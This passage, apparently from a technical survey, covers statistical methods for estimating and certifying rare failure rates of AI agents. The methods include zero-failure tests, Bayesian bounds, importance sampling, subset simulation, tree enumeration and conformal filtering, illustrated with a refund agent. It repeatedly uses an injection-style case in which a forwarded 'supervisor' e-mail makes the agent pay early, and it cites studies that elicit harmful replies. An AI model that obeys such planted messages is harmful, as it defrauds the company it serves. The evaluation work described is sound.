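Related questions cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. In that case, 95 percent intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

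Miller found that standard errors on DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, tripled after a correction for the shared passages. When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. This works when failures are common and there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups of related questions.

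When no failures occur, the results contain no information about ρ. The refund agent that always pays after a forwarded e-mail from a "supervisor", and never otherwise, has ρ = 1, so ten runs of one conversation give no more information than one. It is therefore safer to count prompts than replies. If 1,000 independently drawn prompts produce no failures in ten replies each, the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, not the 3 in 10,000 that counting replies would give. This bound holds for any ρ, because a prompt is at least as likely to produce a failure in ten replies as in one. For the same reason, if the company builds 30,000 test conversations from 300 fraud stories, the safe count is 300, and a test with no failures supports a tolerance of only about 1 in 100.

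If a specification concerns a single input, repeated replies to that input are the right data. Nazeri and colleagues ran one fixed prompt repeatedly and calculated 99 percent intervals for its failure probability. They saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. The replies are independent draws for that prompt, but the intervals don't apply to any other prompt.

### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

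Every tenfold reduction in the tolerance requires ten times as many tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider aircraft software that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour flight. Software at that limit runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

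Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how the rate fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. They extrapolated data from one experimental program and found that it would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this would rarely help with real-time software, which usually processes many inputs a second. The refund agent is more like the exception, because the company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. If each conversation costs 5 cents, demonstrating a failure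 rate below 1 in a million costs about $150,000, and demonstrating one below 1 in a billion costs about $150 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument. They started from a prior distribution that expresses almost complete ignorance of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is then

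$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. So if a company knows nothing else about its agent, 30,000 conversations without a failure give it an even chance that the next 30,000 will also have none. Testers would need to observe a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of another billion. With less testing, most of the confidence has to come from the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could justify a strong enough one. For example, if all ten earlier products of a process met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

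Littlewood and Strigini later denied, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they had set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They wrote that cheap simulation had raised the limit, but that doubts about the test equipment and the judge then matter more. The same doubts apply to the refund agent's simulated conversations.

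Conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), is one response to the problem of justifying a prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, updates every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the worst result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the worst-case prior gives the lowest confidence in the bound that the stated beliefs allow.

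Suppose that earlier evidence makes the company 90 percent sure that its agent's failure rate is at most 0.1 in 10,000, and that it has no other relevant beliefs. The worst-case prior puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly 0.1 in 10,000 and the rest just above the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If θ is the initial 90 percent and a is 0.1 in 10,000, the confidence that the agent meets the tolerance after n conversations without a failure is at least

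$$\frac{\theta(1-a)^n}{\theta(1-a)^n+(1-\theta)(1-\varepsilon)^n}.$$

The company becomes 95 percent sure after about 8,300 conversations. If it starts out only 50 percent sure, it needs about 32,700, which is more than the zero-failure test requires. This 95 percent is a degree of belief about a particular agent, while the test's 95 percent, 1 − δ, describes how often the test procedure is right.

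A tolerance of 1 in a billion is still hard to demonstrate with this method. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most a tenth of that would need about 830 million runs without a failure. But the method can give a much more useful result if the assessor has good reason to believe that the system never fails. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure of this, and the system has run n times without a failure. Even under the worst-case prior, the chance that the next n runs also succeed is about 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for an assessor who starts from ignorance.

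Such a belief is hard to justify for a language model, but much more reasonable for a few lines of ordinary code that block every refund until the identity check has succeeded. A company that needs an extremely low failure rate should therefore enforce the rule with that code, and gather evidence mainly on whether the code is correct and can't be bypassed.

Dependence between runs can undermine even this kind of argument. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor with weak evidence may become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. A long series of successes may mean that failures are rare or that one success makes the next more likely, and a conservative assessor has to allow for the second possibility.

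## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, none containing a jailbreak, to five open models with safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, the model answered 74.0 percent of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

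Some of these failures may be errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The same judge scored all five models, and the low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests a false-positive rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model's replies, though the rate could be higher for another model.

This experiment took more than three million replies per model. Four methods try to measure rare failures with far fewer runs:

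| Method | What the tester needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the model and from an altered copy | An estimate |
| Subset simulation | A score for how close each run came to failing | An estimate |
| Extrapolation | Failure probabilities for a few hundred inputs or more | A forecast |
| Partial enumeration | Token probabilities for one fixed input | A lower and an upper bound |

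### Sampling from a model that fails more often

In importance sampling, the tester samples from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to input x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the copy does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge finds a failure and 0 otherwise. From k replies sampled from the copy, the estimate of the original model's failure probability is

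$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

The estimate weights each reply by P/Q, where P is the original's probability of producing the reply and Q is the copy's. A failure that the copy produces 2,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is right on average because multiplying Q by P/Q gives P.

Suppose that in one fixed conversation the refund agent pays too early with probability 1 in 10,000. An altered copy does so 1 time in 5, and the alteration has multiplied the probability of every failing reply by 2,000. In 500 replies from the copy, the company sees about 100 failures, and its estimate is

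$$\frac{100}{500}\times\frac{1}{2{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The standard error is about 9 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies to be as precise.

The reduction in samples is smaller in practice, because altering a real model does not raise the probability of every failing reply by the same factor, so the weights are unequal. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

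Unequal weights can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose the agent can pay too early in two ways, by a refund or by a goodwill credit, each with probability 0.5 in 10,000. The altered copy pays a refund 1 time in 5 but a goodwill credit only 1 time in 10,000, so a refund has a weight of 0.00025 and a credit has a weight of 0.5. About 95 percent of tests with 500 replies contain no credit and give an estimate near 0.5 in 10,000, half the true value, with a standard error of only about 0.04 in 10,000. In the remaining tests, a single credit adds 10 in 10,000 to the estimate. The estimates average to the true value over many tests, but almost every individual estimate is wrong, and in most tests the standard error is too small to reveal this.

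If the copy never pays a credit, the estimate settles at 0.5 in 10,000 however many samples are drawn. Angell and colleagues therefore require that the copy can produce every reply the original can. One way they ensure this is to draw each token from a weighted average of the two models' distributions, which keeps every weight finite but not necessarily small. With an even mixture, the weight can double at each token, so a reply of 100 tokens could have a weight of up to about 10³⁰. Tossing a coin once per reply to choose between the two models would cap the weights at 2, but the credit would then stay about as rare as in an ordinary test.

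Another refinement is to let the altered copy write only the opening of the reply and the original model write the rest. The weight then depends only on the opening tokens.

A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the weights more uneven. In theory, the best copy would produce only failing replies, in the same relative proportions as the original model produces them. Every sample would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so one reply would be enough to determine it. Building such a copy would require knowing all the failures in advance, so Angell and colleagues instead tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that seemed closest to this ideal.

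They then compared estimates from 1,000 altered samples with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and most agreed. But they left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no failure. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities well below 1 in 10,000, although the paper gives estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. The method requires the model's weights, which a company that rents a model through an online interface usually doesn't have.

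The weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights of the agent's replies. The probabilities of the customer's messages cancel out if the same simulated customer writes them in both cases. After ten replies, the product can vary enormously between conversations, so a fault that the copy rarely shows is even easier to miss.

### Rare inputs

An accurate estimate of the failure probability for one input may be of little use in predicting it for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful replies. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent with the most harmful rewrite.

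To predict how a model will behave on new requests, they estimated the failure probability of each request in a sample. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They tested this on the 7,725 rewrites, using 30 percent to predict the rest, and the predictions were close. However, they seem to have split the rewrites at random without keeping rewrites of the same request together. If so, nearly every request they tested the predictions on had a close paraphrase among those used to make them, and a company can't count on new customers' requests being so similar to the ones it has sampled.

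Sampling replies from an altered agent also doesn't help find the one conversation in 10,000 that contains a forwarded e-mail from a "supervisor". For language models, work on rare inputs goes back to Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). According to Jones and colleagues, the paper estimates the probability that a model using greedy decoding produces one particular token on prompts drawn from a synthetic distribution, so all the rarity comes from the prompts.

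Eshra and colleagues place *Five-Nines*, by Kim and colleagues (2026), in the same line of research. They object that existing methods for rare events typically limit the bad event to specific features of the output, keep the prompt fixed, or need access to the model's internals.

Weighting customer groups by their real shares, as described earlier, is importance sampling applied to inputs. Suppose hostile users make up 1 percent of the refund company's customers but half of its 10,000 test conversations. Each hostile conversation then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the failure rates are 1 in 100 for hostile users and 1 in 100,000 for ordinary customers, as before, the company expects 50 failures in the hostile conversations. These add 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the estimated overall failure rate.

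The true rate is 1.1 in 10,000. The missing 0.1 comes from failures with ordinary customers, and about 95 percent of such tests contain none. The company therefore still needs a separate upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary customers.

### Dividing a rare failure into more likely steps

Subset simulation uses a score s that measures how close a run came to failing. The failure itself is a score of at least τ. The tester sets intermediate levels τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τₘ = τ and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

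$$\Pr[s\ge\tau]=\Pr[s\ge\tau_1]\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr[s\ge\tau_j\mid s\ge\tau_{j-1}].$$

For example, four factors of 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in 10,000, and a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate each factor reasonably well.

RareTrap, the framework of Eshra and colleagues, uses this method with prompts generated from 200 normally distributed random numbers. In one test, the bad event was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, and the score was the length of the reply. The procedure ran as follows:

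1. RareTrap drew 1,000 prompts and measured the replies. The longest tenth had at least about 492 tokens.
2. It kept those 100 prompts and repeatedly made small changes to the random numbers behind them. It accepted a changed prompt only if the reply still reached 492 tokens, and otherwise counted the old prompt again. (A further rule keeps the numbers normally distributed apart from this condition.) With 900 new runs, this gave 1,000 samples of prompts with replies of at least 492 tokens.
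3. The longest tenth of these replies had at least 1,022 tokens. RareTrap repeated step 2 from there and reached a level of 2,243 tokens in the same way.
4. Among 1,000 samples at that level, 233 had replies of at least 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.33 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. An ordinary test of 3,700 runs would produce about one such reply on average. If the samples at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 17 percent of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 140,000 runs to match it. The true error is larger because prompts that descend from the same earlier prompt resemble one another.

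Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In each setting, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95 percent interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in these comparisons. They also warn that ties in the score, such as many replies of exactly the same length, can bias the estimate at each level.

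Unlike importance sampling of replies, RareTrap needs no access to the tested model beyond its outputs, but it does need a score that rises gradually toward failure. Reply length can serve as that score when the failure is an overlong reply, but an improper refund either happens or doesn't. If the company can see token probabilities, it could score each conversation by the highest probability the agent gave to a premature refund command.

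Even this score could miss the forwarded e-mail. Conversations without the e-mail may differ only in how insistent the customer is, so the simulation moves toward more and more insistent customers. Nothing in an ordinary message shows that adding an e-mail would make the agent pay at once. Unless the e-mail appears by chance in the first 1,000 conversations or in a later change, the estimate leaves out this failure, however many levels the company adds.

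### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the most dangerous inputs in a small test. For each input, they first calculate the per-input failure probability p(x). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type, for the score −ln(−ln p(x)). The highest failure probability to expect among n inputs is then approximately

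$$p_{\max}(n)=\exp\!\left(-C\,n^{-c}\right),$$

where C and c are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that the highest failure probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 conversations and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, the forecast for the highest failure probability is about 0.2 percent among 10,000 conversations and 1.7 percent among 100,000.

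Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on attempts to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72 percent of cases.

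The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, those outside a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses must have involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02.

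These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be computed in a single calculation. But a model can convey the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more replies per query and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the harmful information. Their forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This method needed many more replies per query, and they suggested importance sampling to reduce the sampling required.

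A company may care more about the chance of at least one failure in n conversations, each run once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr).$$

With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts of this chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A company can use a forecast with that much error as a warning that trouble is likely after release, but not to show that the agent meets a tolerance.

Jones and colleagues point out that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to show how the most extreme inputs behave. They leave uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to future work. For the refund agent, if 1 conversation in 10,000 contains the forwarded e-mail, a test of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. In that case, the ten worst conversations in the test provide no information about what happens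 when the e-mail arrives.

### Exploring the tree of possible replies

All the replies that a model can give to one input form a tree, in which each branch adds a token. Partial enumeration explores some of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the replies it finds there. In one fixed conversation with the refund agent, the result might be:

| Part of the tree | Total probability |
|---|---|
| Complete replies that obey the rule | 0.9300 |
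| Branches that violate the rule | 0.0003 |
| Unexplored branches | 0.0697 |

The failure probability is at least 0.0003, the total probability of the violating branches found so far. It is at most 0.07, the value it would have if every unexplored branch violated the rule. Both bounds are certain for this input and this judge, so they have no δ. To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, the company would have to explore branches that cover more than 99.99 percent of the probability.

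The search can use any guess about where the failures are, because a bad guess makes the lower bound less useful but not false. Nazeri and colleagues use patterns in the model's internal activations to search first where harmful text seems likely. Because they require the set of forbidden outputs to be a safety set, they can stop at the first violating prefix and count the total probability of its continuations as failure.

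For one harmful prompt to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1.0, this search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the failure probability. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens found no failures and gave a 95 percent interval from 0 to 5.2 percent. That upper limit implies a sample of only about 70 short replies. It is more than 100,000 times the lower bound, so together they don't show whether the failure probability is above or below 1 in 10,000.

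The result is also limited because the judge only checked outputs against a short list of forbidden terms, and the model sampled only from its 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step. At temperature 0.2, the lower bound fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. This doesn't show that the model is safer at that temperature, because the search may have missed most of the failures.

Importance sampling can give a lower bound of the same kind with little extra work. The tester already knows the original model's probability for each failing reply that the altered copy produced. The sum of these probabilities, counting each distinct reply once, can't exceed the true failure probability.

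### Bounds from both sides

A method that only adds up failures can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure. Its program always explores the most probable unfinished branch. It ignores very unlikely tokens to save memory but counts their probability as unexplored, so the bounds remain valid for the full distribution at temperature 1.

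Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private e-mail addresses. For each task, they used 300 prompts that combined a request with adversarial instructions. They compared BEAVER with a sampling method that adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it happens to draw. These are the average bounds on the probability of toxic text from Qwen3-4B:

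| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Sampling distinct replies | 0.3% | 34.6% |

BEAVER's advantage is mainly in the lower bound. On the toxicity task, it showed that Llama-3.3-70B had more than a 10 percent chance of a violation on 279 of the 300 prompts, while the sampling method did so for 34. BEAVER also needed less than a quarter as many calculations per prompt. With the same budget per prompt, the method of Nazeri and colleagues, as reimplemented by Wadhwa and colleagues, identified fewer such prompts than BEAVER. But a 10 percent threshold favours a search that starts with the most probable replies. For a failure with probability near 1 in a million, a search aimed at harmful text is more likely to find anything.

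The replies in these experiments had at most 16 or 32 tokens. As replies get longer, the tree quickly becomes too large to explore. If the most probable token always has probability 0.9, the most probable reply of 32 tokens has a probability of 3.4 percent, but one of 300 tokens has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Almost all the probability is then spread over replies that are each very unlikely, so the upper bound stays close to 1.

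For reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chain and explored only the tree of answers that could follow it. They tested two such models for insecure code, using 10 prompts and 50 chains per prompt. Of the chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22 percent for one model and 49 percent for the other still led to a final answer with more than a 10 percent chance of being insecure. A tester who read only the reasoning would have missed this risk. Because the chains are sampled, estimates of how often this happens are again statistical.

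Like Chaudhary and colleagues, Wadhwa and colleagues combined such calculations with random sampling of prompts. They used a Clopper–Pearson interval to estimate the share of risky prompts. For each model, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in their privacy distribution had more than a 10 percent chance of making the model leak an address. The average failure rate under that distribution must therefore be above 4.2 percent, which is enough to reject a tolerance of 1 percent.

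Showing that a model meets a strict tolerance is much harder. In the toxicity results for Qwen3-4B, the unexplored branches still held 22 percent of the probability on average. To certify the refund agent at 1 in 10,000 this way, the company would have to reduce the average unexplored share to less than 1 in 10,000, even if the explored part contained no failures. The share would have to be lower still to allow for the uncertainty from sampling the conversations.

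## Using conformal methods to abstain or filter until the tolerance is met

If an agent's failure rate is above the tolerance, the company can keep the agent but hold back the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, by refusing, deleting doubtful sentences or passing the case to a person. A confidence score can rank the outputs, but the company also needs a threshold for holding them back. Conformal methods set this threshold with a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases not used in training. Their guarantees hold however badly the score ranks the outputs, but the company has to hold back more when the ranking is poor.

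### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages into twelve departments, and the model gives each department a probability. Let the score of a department be 1 minus its probability, so a high score means a poor fit. The company takes 99 messages whose correct department it knows and records the correct department's score for each. For ε = 0.1, let q be the 90th smallest of these scores. For a new message, the company keeps every department with a score of at most q. The departments it keeps include the correct one with probability at least 0.9.

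The proof only needs ranks. Add the score of the new message's correct department to the 99 others. If the messages are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q exactly when fewer than 90 of the calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it. With n calibration scores, the company uses the k-th smallest, where

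$$k=\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr[\text{correct label kept}] \ge \frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

If k is larger than n, the company has to keep every label. The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality. A model that scored departments at random would satisfy the same guarantee, but the company would keep about 11 of the 12 departments for each message.

### Conformal risk control

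Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended this idea to other kinds of loss under the name conformal risk control. Suppose that the refund agent misstates the refund policy in 5 percent of its replies, and the company wants customers to receive such a reply in at most 1 percent of cases. A filter gives each reply a confidence score and passes replies that score below a threshold λ to a person. The loss in case i, Lᵢ(λ), is 1 if a wrong reply gets through and 0 otherwise. As Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, state the rule, the company uses the smallest λ for which

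$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le \varepsilon ,$$

where R̂(λ) is the average loss over the n calibration cases. The expected loss on a new case is then at most ε. The rule works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. With 999 cases and ε = 0.01, it allows 9 errors, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 0.01.

The extra term 1/(n+1) comes from assuming that the new case is certain to go wrong. To see why this is enough, suppose the company also knew the new case's loss and chose the smallest threshold λ* at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most ε. The order of the cases doesn't affect λ*, so the new case is no worse on average than the others, and its expected loss at λ* is at most ε. The real rule uses a loss of 1 for the new case, which is at least its true loss, so it never gives a threshold below λ*. A stricter filter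 can't increase the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most ε.

Even with no errors, the left side of the inequality is 1/(n+1), so the rule can't meet a tolerance below that except by passing every case to a person. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled cases. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the calibration cases into batches to save model calls and make the threshold more stable. Its correction term depends on the number of batches, so with 1,000 cases in 20 batches, the method can't meet a tolerance below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

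### Average guarantees and Learn Then Test

Those 9,999 cases are about a third of the 29,956 that the zero-failure test needs for the same tolerance at 95 percent confidence. Conformal risk control needs fewer because it gives a weaker guarantee, which applies only to an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A company, however, calibrates once and may use the same threshold for months.

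Suppose the company chooses the loosest threshold that lets no errors through among 9,999 cases. In up to 37 percent of calibrations, the true failure rate at that threshold is above 1 in 10,000. If the company instead allows 9 errors among 999 cases, the true rate can be above 1 percent in about 46 percent of calibrations. The average rate across calibrations stays within the tolerance because the rate is lower in the others.

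Learn Then Test, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, adds a confidence level. For each setting of the filter, the company tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above ε, and it keeps only the settings where it rejects this hypothesis. It corrects for the number of tests so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has a true risk of at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, a single exact binomial test on 999 cases allows 4 errors instead of 9.

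The company can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance, for example from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stopping at the first setting that fails. It then keeps an unacceptable setting only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Learn Then Test can also handle several thresholds at once and losses that sometimes rise as the filter becomes stricter. It assumes independent draws, unlike split conformal prediction, and it may find no acceptable setting.

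*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) states the difference between the two guarantees clearly, but other papers blur it. Overman and Bayati write that conformal risk control keeps the long-run frequency of undesirable events within a quota. With one fixed threshold, the long-run frequency is the true rate at that threshold, which the average guarantee doesn't limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) credits conformal risk control with a bound that holds "with high probability". The procedure Kotte actually uses does have such a bound, because it tests thresholds in a fixed order, as in Learn Then Test.

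### Sets of candidate replies

Split conformal prediction scores every possible label, which is impossible for free text. Quach and colleagues instead calibrate a procedure that samples replies from the model:

1. Sample a reply.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to a reply already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or when the sampling budget runs out.

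Learn Then Test jointly chooses the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts then produce a set containing an acceptable reply. In one application, the replies are radiology reports, which are acceptable if their findings match an expert's. Quach and colleagues also mark individual phrases or sentences that are likely to be correct, and give a separate guarantee for these.

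The procedure removes nothing that the user needs, but the user has to find the acceptable reply. This could work for a support worker who chooses among drafts, but not for an agent that has to act alone. Extra samples help only on questions the model sometimes gets right. If each reply independently has a 0.6 probability of being acceptable, three replies include an acceptable one 94 percent of the time. If the model always gets the same 60 percent of questions right and never the others, the figure stays at 60 percent for any number of samples.

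### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, returns one reply with the doubtful claims removed. A program splits the reply into claims, and a model gives each one a confidence score.

The guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks. For each of 99 calibration replies, the company records the highest confidence score of any false claim, or zero if all the claims are true. It uses the 90th smallest of these values as a threshold and deletes every claim in a new reply that doesn't score above it. A false claim remains only if the highest score of any false claim in the new reply is above the threshold, which happens with probability at most 0.1.

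If one confident error is common in the calibration replies, the threshold rises above that error's score, and the filter deletes many true claims too. Deletions can also damage the remaining text. If the refund agent writes, "Send the parcel back by Friday. We'll then refund you within two days," and the filter removes the first sentence, the customer doesn't know what to do. The filter can even delete every claim, and the empty reply then counts as correct.

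### Changing which replies the model gives

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) filter whole replies instead of editing them. They sample 20 replies to each prompt and have GPT-4o score each claim, assuming the earlier claims are true. A reply's score is the product of its claims' scores. The method discards replies that score below a calibrated threshold, then draws at random from the remaining replies and a standard refusal.

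The refusal starts with 10 percent of the probability, and the 20 replies share the rest equally. The method refuses 10 percent of the time even if all 20 replies pass the threshold, 69 percent of the time if only one passes, and every time if none does. It therefore gives complete answers to easy questions and mostly refuses hard ones, while claim removal shortens answers more evenly.

Raising the threshold can discard correct replies and so increase the share of errors among those that remain. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, so Emmenegger and colleagues replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The finite-sample guarantee applies to drawing from the 20 sampled replies, but for draws from the model's full distribution, it holds only in the limit of many calibration samples per prompt.

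They compared this method with their own version of claim removal, using Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets on the biographies. In mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones, claim removal left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60 percent factual replies. The sampling method lost less, and the solutions it did give became more complete as the target rose.

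The results for biographies were more mixed. GPT-5.4, as judge, rated the sampling method's replies as more complete and helpful when the method gave a reply, but rated claim removal higher when refusals were counted too. The sampling method's biographies were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. The same model labelled the claims as true or false, so its labelling mistakes affect the measured error rates.

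### Switching between models

Overman and Bayati's Conformal Arbitrage passes difficult cases to a better model. A cheap model scores every possible answer, and the software keeps the answers whose scores are within λ of the highest. If only one remains, the software gives that answer. Otherwise the more expensive model, the Guardian, chooses among those that remain. In a test on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of common misconceptions, the cheap model was GPT-4.1 nano and the Guardian was GPT-4.1. Each trial used 400 questions for calibration and 284 for testing, and the results are averages over 30 trials:

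| Policy | Accuracy | Questions sent to the Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| Tolerance 0.25 | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.19 |
| Tolerance 0.10 | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.41 |
| Tolerance 0.05 | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

The customer always gets an answer, so the method costs money but removes no content. The tolerance in this test limits the accuracy lost relative to the Guardian, not the share of answers that are wrong. With a tolerance of 0.10, accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which is within the limit, but 23.4 percent of the answers were wrong. The calibrated switch was 3.1 points more accurate than random switching at the same cost when the tolerance was 0.10, and 1.1 points less accurate when it was 0.25. Overman and Bayati tested only tasks with a fixed list of answers, and they note that free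 text would need specially designed losses.

### How many cases a filter must refuse

A filter that doesn't improve the answers can lower the error rate among the answers it releases only by refusing cases. The minimum share of refusals follows from a short calculation. Let μ be the average loss without a filter, with losses between 0 and 1, and let r be the share of cases that the filter releases. If the average loss among released answers is at most ε, these answers contribute at most εr to μ. The refused cases contribute at most 1 − r, so

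$$\mu \le \varepsilon r + (1-r), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-r \ge \frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For example, Qwen2.5-72B had an average loss μ of 0.24 when finding names of people, places and organizations in news articles. To meet a tolerance ε of 0.10, it must refuse at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6 percent, of cases. The 3-billion-parameter version had an average loss of 0.42, so it must refuse at least 35.6 percent. Kotte calls this minimum the abstention floor and notes that it rises to (μ − ε)/(M − ε) if no loss can exceed some M below 1.

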